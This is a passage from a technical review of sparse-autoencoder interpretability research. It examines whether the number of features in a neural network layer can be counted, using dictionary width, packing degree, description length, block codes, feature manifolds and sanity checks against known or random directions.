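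Persistence tests individual latents but does not yet give a total. The number of latents that pass keeps rising as the tested dictionary gets wider, and nobody knows how many atoms there are. A latent that persists in dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents might still split in a larger one. The threshold is also loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

The hierarchy test has a more serious complication. At a width of 512, one Gemini latent responded to most words beginning with "a". At 2,048, the best latent for "a" responded to only 24 per cent of words beginning with "ab" and 34 per cent of those beginning with "ap", because those prefixes had latents of their own. At 131,072, a latent for "a" responded to over 90 per cent of both groups, and the narrower latents were still there. The broad feature had split and then returned, as predicted. However,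 Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 along with the width. When they allowed 128 at the smaller widths too, the drop in coverage disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, some changes that researchers attribute to width come from the limit on L0.

In the meta-SAE experiment, latents from a wide dictionary were composites of latents from a narrow one. Peng and colleagues also did the reverse. They took a latent that responded to several senses of "transform" from a dictionary of 4,096 and rebuilt its direction from 17 directions in the dictionary of 131,072, including ones for the Transformers films and for electrical transformers. Rebuilding one dictionary's directions from another's therefore doesn't establish which dictionary contains the atoms.

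Embedding models may also be a favourable case. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the residual streams of language models, where most of the evidence against canonical units comes from.

### Counting without a dictionary

Packing degree, the measure proposed by Shi and colleagues, does not involve dictionary width at all. It starts from a list of features, each with a direction and a known value fᵢ on every input. The quality of a decoder's estimate f̂ᵢ is

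R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ),

where E is the average over inputs. For a tolerance ε and a class of decoders Ψ, the packing degree is

κ(ε, Ψ) = |F| / d,

where F is the largest set of listed features that meets two conditions. Each direction in F must overlap with at least one other in F, and a single decoder from Ψ must recover every feature in F with R² of at least 1 − ε. Because of the first condition, a layer that gives each of d features its own perpendicular direction has a packing degree of 0, not 1. The measure equals features per dimension only when the features overlap.

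In the example of two features stored as +1 and −1 on one coordinate, a tolerance of 10 per cent gives a packing degree of 0 for linear decoders and 2 for a ReLU decoder, provided each feature's probability p is at most 1/11 in the ReLU case. Lowering p doesn't help a linear decoder, because the squared correlation between the coordinate and either feature is p²(1−p)² / [p(1−p) · 2p(1−p)] = 1/2 for every p.

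The packing degree also depends on how often the features occur. If p is 0.2 and the directions stay the same, even the best nonlinear decoder leaves about 24 per cent unexplained, and the packing degree at the same tolerance is 0.

The formula doesn't need a dictionary, but it does need a list of the features. It compares a decoder's output with the true value of each feature, so someone has to know those values in advance, as the experimenters do in a toy model. SAE latents cannot replace the true values, because a ReLU SAE's own encoder counts as a ReLU decoder and would recover every latent perfectly. If all the live latents overlapped with others, the packing degree would be the number of live latents divided by d, which would again depend on dictionary width.

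Lists of features made by people are so far too short to show a packing degree above 1, which for Gemini's 3,072 coordinates would take more than 3,072 recoverable features. For their hierarchy tests, Peng and colleagues used 834 labelled properties, made up of 242 word prefixes, 93 countries and continents, and 499 groups of organisms. Even if one decoder recovered all of them, the packing degree for this list would be about 0.27. Such a low value would prove little, because it leaves out every feature that is not on the list. Shi and colleagues also note that a failed attempt at recovery cannot establish a packing degree of 1 or less, because that would require ruling out every decoder in the class.

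A review of the field's open questions found no reported packing degree for any trained network. It concludes that the question "How many features does a model have?" needs rewording before anyone can answer it. The number of features a layer can represent differs from the number a decoder can read back together and from the number a network can compute. None of these is the dictionary width, which is the number of latents in the dictionary. The review also concludes that research has not established a unique width.

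### What a stated criterion can still select

Supporters of a loss budget or of description length can accept most of this. They need a rule that picks one width for a stated purpose, and such a rule can work even if other widths reveal real distinctions. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared had similar L0 but very different errors, so a limit on error can be used to select one. Of the eight, the smallest with a squared error below 2 has 3,072 latents, or 4 per dimension. With a limit of 1.5, the smallest has 12,288 latents, or 16 per dimension.

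Their published figures also allow a rough estimate of description length. The bound of Ayonrinde and colleagues, with 7 bits per active value, gives the bits for the active latents. If the remaining error behaves like Gaussian noise spread evenly over the coordinates, recording it to a fixed fine precision takes (d/2) log₂(squared error) bits plus a constant. The last column shows how far the sum of these two parts is above the lowest sum.

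| Latents | Per dimension | L0 | Squared error | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 75 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 73 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 77 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 65 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 50 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 21 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 45 |

The description is shortest at 49,152 latents. Doubling the width again would add about 42 bits for naming latents even if L0 stayed the same, but the lower error saves only 33. Sending the decoder once for the 300 million training tokens would add less than 2 bits per token to any row. The result is tentative because all eight SAEs had the same amount of training, and the widest may have needed more.

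The selected dictionary is the one the meta-SAE broke into parts, so the shortest description in this family does not consist of indivisible units. The example of colours and shapes suggests why. If every input has one colour and one shape, with all nine combinations equally likely, a code that describes each latent separately needs 6 × H(1/3), or about 5.5 bits per input, for the six properties, and 9 × H(1/9), or about 4.5 bits, for the nine combinations. Over enough inputs, this saving exceeds the bits needed to describe the three extra directions. Supporters of description length can defend nine as the number of units that gives the shortest description, but not as the number of indivisible properties the network represents.

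## How the choice of code and of unit changes the shortest description

The estimate that 49,152 latents give the shortest description for GPT-2 small was based on three choices: 7 bits for every active value, a dictionary that adds almost nothing per token, and single directions as the unit counted. Any count by description length requires these choices, and the activations do not determine them. The count is stable only if the width that gives the shortest description stays about the same when the choices change.

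### Bits per value

By the bound of Ayonrinde and colleagues, L0 (B + log₂ D), doubling the width at equal error shortens the description if L0 falls by more than a fraction

1 / (B + log₂ D + 1).

In their GPT-2 example, with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, doubling the dictionary shortens the description only if it removes more than 4.4 per cent of the active latents, or about three. This threshold rises to 5.1 per cent at 4 bits per value and falls to 3.2 per cent at 16 bits. It also falls slowly as the dictionary size D grows, so if every doubling removed the same share of the active latents, once one doubling shortened the description, all later ones would too. The description length therefore has a minimum only because further doublings remove a smaller share of the active latents, and the value of D at that minimum depends on how quickly the share falls.

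The table illustrates this with invented L0 values for five dictionaries that have the same error. The entries are in bits per token. The last column uses 7 bits per value but encodes only which latents are active, not their order.

| Latents | L0 | 4 bits per value | 7 bits | 16 bits | 7 bits, order left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 70 | 1,233 | 1,443 | 2,073 | 1,110 |
| 25,000 | 65 | 1,210 | 1,405 | 1,990 | 1,102 |
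| 50,000 | 62 | 1,216 | 1,402 | 1,960 | 1,118 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 1,237 | 1,417 | 1,957 | 1,144 |
| 200,000 | 59 | 1,275 | 1,452 | 1,983 | 1,186 |

The shortest description uses 25,000 latents at 4 bits, 50,000 at 7 bits and 100,000 at 16 bits. In a layer with 768 coordinates, these widths correspond to 33, 65 and 130 latents per dimension. Higher precision favours wider dictionaries because they need fewer active latents, and each one removed saves more bits. At 7 bits, leaving out the order moves the best width back to 25,000. In the 7-bit column, the description lengths for widths from 25,000 to 100,000 differ by only about 1 per cent.

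Ayonrinde and colleagues round the values as coarsely as the error tolerance allows, so the tolerance largely determines B. But an SAE that starts well inside the tolerance has more room for rounding than one that barely meets it, so B can differ between candidate SAEs. Ramírez and Sapiro used one fixed rounding step in all their experiments, because finer steps brought no practical advantage on their image patches. In a typical patch, identifying the active directions took more bits than stating their sizes.

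Their code also used context. The probability that a direction was active in one patch depended on whether the neighbouring patches to the west, north and north-west had used that direction. A similar code for a language model would need few bits to describe a latent that stays active through hundreds of tokens of French, but would help much less with a latent for an isolated word. It could therefore favour a different dictionary than a code that treats each token separately would.

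### The dictionary and the size of the sample

At realistic sample sizes, the decoder bits that Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out can still change which of two widths gives the shorter description. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 latents in GPT-2 small adds 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. If the wider dictionary saves 10 bits per token, it gives the shorter total only after about 15 million tokens. In the 7-bit column above, it saves about 3 bits per token, so it would need more than 50 million tokens.

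These figures are illustrative and depend on the precision of the directions. Ramírez and Sapiro's rule of ½ log₂ n bits per number, where n is the sample size, gives about 12 bits here. At that precision, the 10-bit saving offsets the bits needed to describe the extra directions after about 24 million tokens instead of 15 million.

The same arithmetic applies to a single latent. Storing its direction takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, so a latent that saves 20 bits each time it is active must be active about 300 times to shorten the total description. In a sample of 300 million tokens, a latent that is active on one token in a million roughly breaks even. In 3 billion tokens, so does a latent that is active on one token in ten million. If a latent's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, about ten times as many latents shorten the description when there is ten times as much data, ignoring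 the extra bits needed to identify each latent in a longer list.

A count that includes the dictionary therefore depends on the sample as well as the layer. This dependence weakens as the sample grows, unless researchers with more data also train wider dictionaries, as they usually do. Comparing two layers at the same sample size avoids part of the problem, but the widths that give the shortest descriptions could still change at another sample size.

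### Codes that follow a hierarchy

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider codes that send some latents only when others are active. Their example is a pair of features, "animal" and "bird". Every bird is an animal, so the code can first send whether an animal is present and mention birds only if the answer is yes. With p_A and p_B as the probabilities of the two features, this tree code takes

H(p_A) + p_A · H(p_B / p_A)

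bits per input. An ordinary SAE would tend to learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which are never active together. Describing those two separately takes H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B). If 10 per cent of inputs contain an animal and 3 per cent contain a bird, the results are as follows.

| Latents | Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, other animals | Separate | 0.10 | 0.560 |
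| All animals, birds | Separate | 0.13 | 0.663 |
| All animals, birds | Tree | 0.13 | 0.557 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the tree code always takes fewer bits than the two exclusive latents, though only about half a per cent fewer in this example. The choice of code matters more because it changes which dictionary has the shorter description. This is the dictionary without a general animal latent if the code describes latents separately, and the dictionary with one if the code is a tree, which minimising L0 would never select.

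With one kind of animal, both dictionaries have two latents, but with several kinds their counts can differ. Suppose the 10 per cent consists of five equally common kinds of animal. A flat dictionary with one latent for each kind takes 5 H(0.02), or 0.707 bits per input. A tree adds a general animal latent, making six. If it sends a separate yes or no for each kind whenever an animal is present, it takes 0.830 bits, more than the flat dictionary. If it instead names one of the five kinds, it takes 0.701 bits, slightly less than the flat dictionary. Whether the layer has five features or six therefore depends on whether the code uses the fact that the kinds exclude one another. Stating the sixth direction also takes 6,144 bits, so even with the shorter code, the tree gives a shorter total only after about a million inputs.

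A tree code saves bits whenever one latent is active only alongside another, even if their meanings are unrelated. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) shows that this condition alone often pairs unrelated concepts as parent and child, and adds a second condition, on reconstruction, to link the two levels more closely. SAEs trained to satisfy both conditions learn hierarchical pairs much better than existing designs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains that a penalty on total activation favours a single latent aligned with the input over two that are active together. Ordinary SAEs may therefore contain few pairs that a tree code can use, so a fair test of tree codes would need dictionaries trained for hierarchy.

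### Several codes for one activation vector

Even with a fixed dictionary, there can be more than one way to describe an activation vector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several sparse codes can represent the same vector equally well. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions v₁, v₂ and v₃, where v₃ = v₂ − 3v₁. Then

v₁ + v₂ = 4v₁ + v₃.

Both combinations have two latents and give exactly the same vector, so we cannot choose between them by sparsity or error. But one uses latent 1 at a strength of 1 with latent 2, and the other uses latent 1 at a strength of 4 with latent 3, so they may suggest different explanations. If the latents' verbal labels are even slightly inaccurate, these explanations could read very differently. The incoherence argument against SAE explanations is that a dictionary therefore does not determine a single explanation for each activation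 vector.

Supporters of description length reply that the two codes usually differ in length. Suppose latent 1 has a strength near 1 on half of the inputs where it is active, and near 4 on one in 64 of them. Stating the first value takes 1 bit and stating the second takes 6, so the first code is shorter unless latent 3 takes far fewer bits to send than latent 2. Making this argument requires knowing the actual distribution of each latent's values. Under the bound L0 (B + log₂ D), both codes have the same length.

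The reply is weaker than it seems, because those distributions depend on the encoder that produced the codes. If an encoder always chose the second code, latent 3 would be common and a strength of 4 would be typical for latent 1, so the second code would become the shorter one. A comparison of description lengths therefore has to cover complete encodings of the dataset, not two codes for one vector. That comparison favours consistency, since an encoder that switches arbitrarily between the two codes makes its output harder to predict.

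The ambiguity also affects the count, because two encoders with the same dictionary and the same error can give different numbers of features. For example, latent 3 counts as live if the encoder uses it on some inputs, but it is dead and left out of the count if the encoder never uses it.

### Blocks instead of directions

Fel and colleagues keep description length as the criterion but change the unit to a subspace. They group the dictionary's directions into blocks, and each block is active or inactive as a whole. An active block can produce any point in the small subspace that its directions span. Whether a block is active depends only on the overall size of its output, so it makes no difference which directions describe its subspace.

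With G blocks of b directions each, k of them active, the description length per token is

log₂ C(G, k) + L(values) + L(error) + L(dictionary) / N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G and N is the number of tokens. The second and third terms assign bits according to variance. A component with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits when the allowed distortion is δ, so components much smaller than δ take almost none.

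Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly in naming which directions are active. Naming 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. At three directions per block, those blocks contain 48 of the dictionary's 24,576 directions, and naming the 48 individually takes about 497 bits. Both codes also send 48 values, so the block code saves about 333 bits per token. However, it cannot combine one direction from each of 48 different blocks. If the remaining error resembles Gaussian noise spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the block code could leave about 80 per cent more squared error than the individual code before its total description was no longer shorter.

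To find the best block size, Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on the last layer of DINOv3, with 1 to 32 directions per block, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 of them active. In one of the three designs they compared, the directions within each block are perpendicular. At the distortion that classification tolerates, this design gave the shortest description with blocks of two to four directions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. Blocks of one direction, which amount to an ordinary SAE with signed values, gave longer descriptions at every width and sparsity.

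The best block size also depended on the design. When the directions within a block could take any angle, the best size was between one and three directions, so a single direction was sometimes the best unit. A third design, which shrinks whole blocks with a penalty, allowed the largest blocks but left more error.

The grid also gave blocks one advantage, because its single-direction dictionaries stopped at 32,768 directions, while some block dictionaries had well over 100,000. Description length takes this difference in size into account, but a wider single-direction dictionary might have narrowed the gap.

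Fel and colleagues also tested the units on synthetic data, where the true features were known. They made the data by adding together a few features at a time, some of them single directions and others circles, spheres and similar shapes. On average, the best-matching block reconstructed 93 to 97 per cent of each feature's variance, close to the possible 99 per cent, while the best-matching latent of an ordinary SAE reconstructed about 53 per cent. Blocks can therefore recover such units when they exist, but the comparison puts the SAE at a disadvantage because a single direction can never reconstruct a whole circle.

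A block may not use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 if a block's output varies along one direction and b if it varies equally along all b of them. The average levelled off near 3, even for blocks of 16 directions, and they conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional. They also measured the effective rank, which is the exponential of an entropy, like the number of effective features, but over the shares of variance within a block. In two of the three designs, it came to about two-thirds of the available dimensions at b = 16, or around ten. The stable rank gives much less weight to minor directions, so a typical feature could have three dimensions or ten, depending on how much its smaller variations count.

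### One curve feature or many curve detectors

Google's image classifier InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on its early layers and found latents that matched the known neurons, and others for orientations that no neuron covered. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE split it mainly into three latents: one for each orientation and one for both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the latent for both weakened and the other two strengthened. The number of curve latents therefore depends partly on the penalty.

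Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family. In this description, the curve detectors are different readings of one feature, and a curve's orientation is a position within that feature. The count falls from one latent per range of orientations to one block.

They then rotated artificial curves through a full circle and recorded how the block's output changed. About 59 per cent of the variance followed a pattern that repeats once per turn, 18 per cent one that repeats twice, and 12 per cent one that repeats three times. To check that the second and third patterns were not artefacts, they gave the same block an input with only the first pattern plus random noise. The second and third patterns had 470 and 314 times as much variance in the real output as in this control. Both patterns were even more prominent in the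 network's raw response, so the block did not create them.

Each pattern traces a loop in its own plane, so the three together need six dimensions. They fit in one block because Fel and colleagues gave it 16 directions. With three directions per block, a size that description length favoured in DINOv3, this curve feature would need at least two blocks. Using one block size for the whole dictionary can therefore split large features across blocks and leave unused dimensions in blocks that hold small ones, so the number of blocks may not equal the number of features.

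### How many latents a curved feature absorbs

The curve detectors are a case of tiling, in which many latents each cover a small part of one continuous feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* asks how far tiling could inflate a count. It treats training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents, training minimises

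Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = D,

where Lᵢ is the loss that remains on that feature. A feature with a single direction needs one latent, and further latents do not help. For a curved feature, the loss may keep falling, for instance in proportion to n^(−β). An additional latent may then do more good on a common curved feature than on a rare feature that has none.

If every feature has a loss of this form, feature frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), and β is smaller than α, then the number of features that receive any latents grows only as D^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents cover about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Dividing the dictionary's width by d would have overstated the number of features per dimension about 33-fold.

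Real SAEs may not behave this way. Spheres of six to eight dimensions could absorb more than 10,000 latents each, with β around 0.05, but only when every point was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. The researchers consider this the best argument against severe tiling.

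That result may depend on the type of SAE. They used SAEs whose latents switch on above a threshold, so each latent is active on every point beyond a flat boundary. If all points lie at the same distance from the centre, such a boundary can cut off a short arc. If the distance varies, a boundary close enough to the centre to include weak examples also includes a wide arc of strong ones. A top-k SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents, compares them with one another, so it can divide a feature by angle at any strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference for the days of the week in Llama-3.1 8B, where top-k SAEs divided the space by angle and SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it along straight boundaries. The two-per-dimension limit may therefore not hold for the top-k SAEs in wide use today.

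The evidence on α is also weak. In two SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the frequency of latents fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which the researchers interpreted as α of about 0.7 and 0.5. But their own formula gives the exponent as −(1+α), so α would be negative, at about −0.26 and −0.43. Severe tiling would then be unlikely, because β would exceed α. However, this inference assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature, which would not hold if the SAEs tile. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs tile severely.

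Bhalla and colleagues found that in layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B, concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year lie along smooth curves or surfaces. They trained SAEs of five types with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents and, for each of these curved features, added the most useful latents one at a time. The variance explained kept rising well beyond the number of latents needed to span the feature's subspace.

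Most SAEs represented calendar years with overlapping latents rather than neat tiles. Some latents responded to a particular final digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, where many overlapping latents share a feature and no compact group accounts for it. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, compact groups were most common at an intermediate L0, and raising L0 further produced dilution. So L0 affects how many latents represent a curved feature, even if the feature stays the same.

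Many tiles can give a shorter description than one block if the feature occurs often enough. Suppose 24 latents tile a circle of radius 1 in a layer with 768 coordinates, with one latent active at a time. Naming the active latent takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and its value is nearly constant. A block of two directions requires two values instead, and describing them separately takes about 6.2 bits to reach the same error. The block needs 22 fewer directions, which saves about 135,000 bits, but the tiles save about 1.6 bits per occurrence, so their total is shorter once the feature has occurred about 85,000 times.

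A joint code for the two values removes this advantage, because it can use the fact that the points lie on a circle and so needs only about 4.6 bits, the same as the tiles. Since the block is now the unit of interpretation, joint coding within it does not violate independent additivity. The tiles also lose most of their advantage if the feature's strength varies, because their code must then include a value too. The shortest description of a curved feature can therefore contain either 24 units or one, depending on whether the code describes the values inside a block separately or jointly.

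Another option is to train an ordinary SAE and then merge latents that belong to the same curved feature. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of finding such groups, using three latents each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Measures based on which latents are active together separated the three groups, but similarity between the latents' directions did not. One of the successful measures was a statistical model that also detects latents that exclude one another. On a full dictionary, the statistical model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific text. Counting groups instead of latents would reduce the number of units without retraining. But Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

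### Features per dimension when features have several dimensions

Once a feature can have several dimensions, the number of features per dimension no longer shows whether a layer is in superposition. Bhalla and colleagues instead add up the dimensions kᵢ of the subspace each feature i lies in. Superposition arises when this sum exceeds the layer's dimension d, because the subspaces then have to overlap. Both the number of features divided by d and the sum of the kᵢ divided by d are therefore worth reporting. The two ratios are equal when every feature has one dimension.

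| Description | Features per dimension | Summed dimensions per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in 2 dimensions, 24 latents | 12 | 12 |
| Circle in 2 dimensions, one block of two | 0.5 | 1 |
| 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions | 32 | 32 |
| 8,192 blocks of three in 768 dimensions | 10.7 | 32 |
| 300 three-dimensional features in 768 dimensions | 0.4 | 1.2 |

For the circle, changing the unit removes the appearance of superposition, because the 24 latents only divided a plane that the layer represents without overlap. Grouping 24,576 latents into blocks of three cuts the number of features to a third, but the 24,576 directions still have to share 768 dimensions. The last row has fewer features than dimensions, yet their subspaces cannot all be independent, so a ratio of features to dimensions below 1 does not rule out superposition.

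The packing degree of Shi and colleagues avoids part of this problem because each feature on its list has one value and one direction. A three-dimensional feature would count as three items, so the packing degree is closer to the second ratio.

The second ratio needs its own error tolerance, because the number of dimensions in a feature depends on how much of its variation must be included. The curve feature in InceptionV1 has two dimensions if 59 per cent of the block's variance is enough, four at 77 per cent and six at 89 per cent. In a layer of such features, raising the requirement from 59 to 89 per cent would triple the summed dimensions without adding any features.

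## Whether the count reflects the network, its data or the fitting method

Once researchers agree on a code, a unit and an error budget, one dictionary gives the shortest description. That dictionary may reflect which properties occur together in the measured text, or which solutions the training procedure tends to find, rather than the network's own features.

### What it costs to keep concepts separate

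Mencattini and colleagues study the influence of the data by adding a third budget to rate and distortion. They assume that activations come from known concepts, each with its own direction. A latent is monosemantic if it points along a single concept and polysemantic if it mixes several. If cᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between latent i and concept j, the polysemanticity of a dictionary of D latents is

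P = (1/D) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ²).

P is 0 if every latent lines up with one concept. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 1/2 to the sum. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is then

R*(ε, P₀) = the smallest L0 of any SAE with distortion ≤ ε and polysemanticity ≤ P₀.

"Rate" here means L0, not bits. Lowering the polysemanticity limit P₀ rules out some SAEs and admits no new ones, so the smallest L0 among the remaining SAEs can only rise or stay the same. For the same reason, lowering P₀ at a fixed L0 can only raise the distortion or leave it unchanged. Both results hold for any data.

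Calculating its size takes stronger assumptions. Mencattini and colleagues give the concepts perpendicular directions of length 1 and make each one either fully present or absent. The SAE has no offsets, and each latent adds one concept or an equally weighted sum of several. If a monosemantic SAE never reports an absent concept and never reports one twice, then

distortion + L0 = expected number of active concepts.

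In a monosemantic SAE, each concept present in an input adds 1 to L0 if its latent fires, or 1 to the squared error if it doesn't. Suppose two concepts always occur together, on 10 per cent of inputs. The average L0 and average squared error then add up to 0.2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions would reconstruct both concepts exactly with an average L0 of 0.1, half of what the monosemantic SAE needs.

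The identity does not apply to superposition, because d dimensions hold only d perpendicular directions. Mencattini and colleagues studied superposition in a toy experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions and an average of about 0.6 concepts active per input. They trained SAEs with one to eight active latents and various penalties on polysemanticity. Less polysemantic SAEs had higher error or higher L0. The experiment therefore supports the trade-off in a layer with superposition, but not the exact identity.

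### The same network on different text

How often concepts occur together determines whether merging them reduces the error. Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, but only two latents, and the best monosemantic SAE leaves out i. Replacing the latent for j with a joint latent, active only when i and j are both present, lowers the error if

P(i and j) > P(j without i).

Merging therefore helps if i is present on more than half of the inputs where j is present. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition concerns joint occurrence, not correlation. For example, two independent concepts satisfy it if each is present on 60 per cent of inputs. But if i is present on less than half of inputs, as any sparse feature is, i and j must be positively correlated to satisfy it.

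These probabilities depend on the text. Suppose j occurs on 10 per cent of inputs in each of two document collections, but i occurs with it 70 per cent of the time in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The best pair of latents then covers all three concepts in the first collection but only two in the second, although the network's directions are the same.

The shortest description also depends on the text. In the earlier two-feature case, it had two or three latents, depending on how often the features occurred together. If they always occur together, one latent is enough for the same two directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions.

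No one has measured how much the choice of text changes the best dictionary width for a trained language model. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, whose embedding dictionaries shared only some directions when trained on different text, though part of the difference came from the random seed. Still, two layers can be compared only on the same text, and even then their ranking could change with a different collection of text.

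Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or distortion requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimiser. That follows if the SAEs are already optimal, but trained SAEs may be far from optimal, in which case the architecture can matter a great deal.

### Recovering directions that the experimenters chose

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find features that are known in advance. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each active independently on 0.625 per cent of inputs, so an average input had 20 active features. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20), and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

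One design, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. It explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Two other designs did about as badly. An ordinary top-k SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions from the same data. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, and the other designs failed because of how they fitted it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

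In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly those of the most common features. The four dictionaries had the same width, the same target L0 and nearly the same error, so counting at a fixed loss budget would have given the same number for all four. That number would have been correct because the experimenters had set the width to the true number of features.

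Lower error can also come with worse recovery of the features. Bal trained top-k SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. The last column uses the same rough estimate as earlier for GPT-2, with 7 bits per active value and Gaussian coding of the error.

| Active latents | Squared error | Features recovered | Extra bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
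| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% | 104 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% | 53 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% | 0 |

A loss budget of 0.005 would rule out the only dictionary that recovered every feature. With 9 or 13 active latents in eight dimensions, an SAE can rebuild almost any vector without using the right directions. Choosing by description length works better here, because the additional active latents take more bits than the lower error saves. But all four dictionaries have 16 latents per dimension, while the true number is 2.75 features per dimension, so choosing the right sparsity did not give the right number of features.

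Even a matching direction may not mean that the SAE has found the feature. In a poorly trained SAE, Bal found that for 17 of the 22 features, the best-matching latent was never active when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, this was true of two features. One cause is that a matching rule that ignores sign can match one latent to two opposite features (an antipodal pair), even though the latent responds to only one of them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that latents from two SAEs can share a direction but have activations with zero similarity, or have identical activation patterns but perpendicular directions, even if both SAEs reconstruct the data exactly. The number of recovered features therefore depends on whether a match requires the same direction, the same activity or both.

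The result also depends on whether several latents may match one feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, pairs each latent with at most one true feature direction. It separately reports how many different features the latents track, which shows when a dictionary contains many copies of the same feature.

### Dictionaries held near random directions

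The true features in real activations are unknown, so researchers judge the latents by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high score requires learned directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one control, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the other parameters. In the soft-frozen control, they also trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

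The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on a test of how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. They matched or exceeded the trained SAEs on a test of editing facts in the model's output. With 160 active latents, a soft-frozen SAE explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for the fully trained one. The SAE with a fully fixed decoder explained only 58 per cent.

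The "near random" restriction leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The gap between 58 and 79 per cent suggests that this learned component matters. The soft-frozen result still shows that the usual scores cannot establish that latents point along the network's features. Both dictionaries would also meet a budget of 25 per cent unexplained variance, with the same 32 latents per dimension.

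At least one test better separates trained SAEs from SAEs with frozen random decoders. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to reproduce the effect of changing the prompt, and the SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than the trained ones. However, the test covers only one task, so it can't validate a whole dictionary.

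A benchmark can also score a good dictionary poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect "oracle" dictionary of 4,096 true directions with their exact activations. On one common benchmark score, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, the oracle ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues compared nine scores with their theory and found that none clearly tracked polysemanticity. But their theory concerns the best possible SAE at each budget, so two imperfect SAEs can break the predicted order even if the score is sound.

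Changing only the random seed is another way to check the fitting method's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M. Longer training increased the share of latents that the SAEs had in common, but wider dictionaries reduced it. Many of the unshared latents were more active than the shared ones. Counting only the latents that recur across seeds would exclude some that arose by chance in training, but the count would still depend on dictionary width and training time.

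### Networks that have learned nothing

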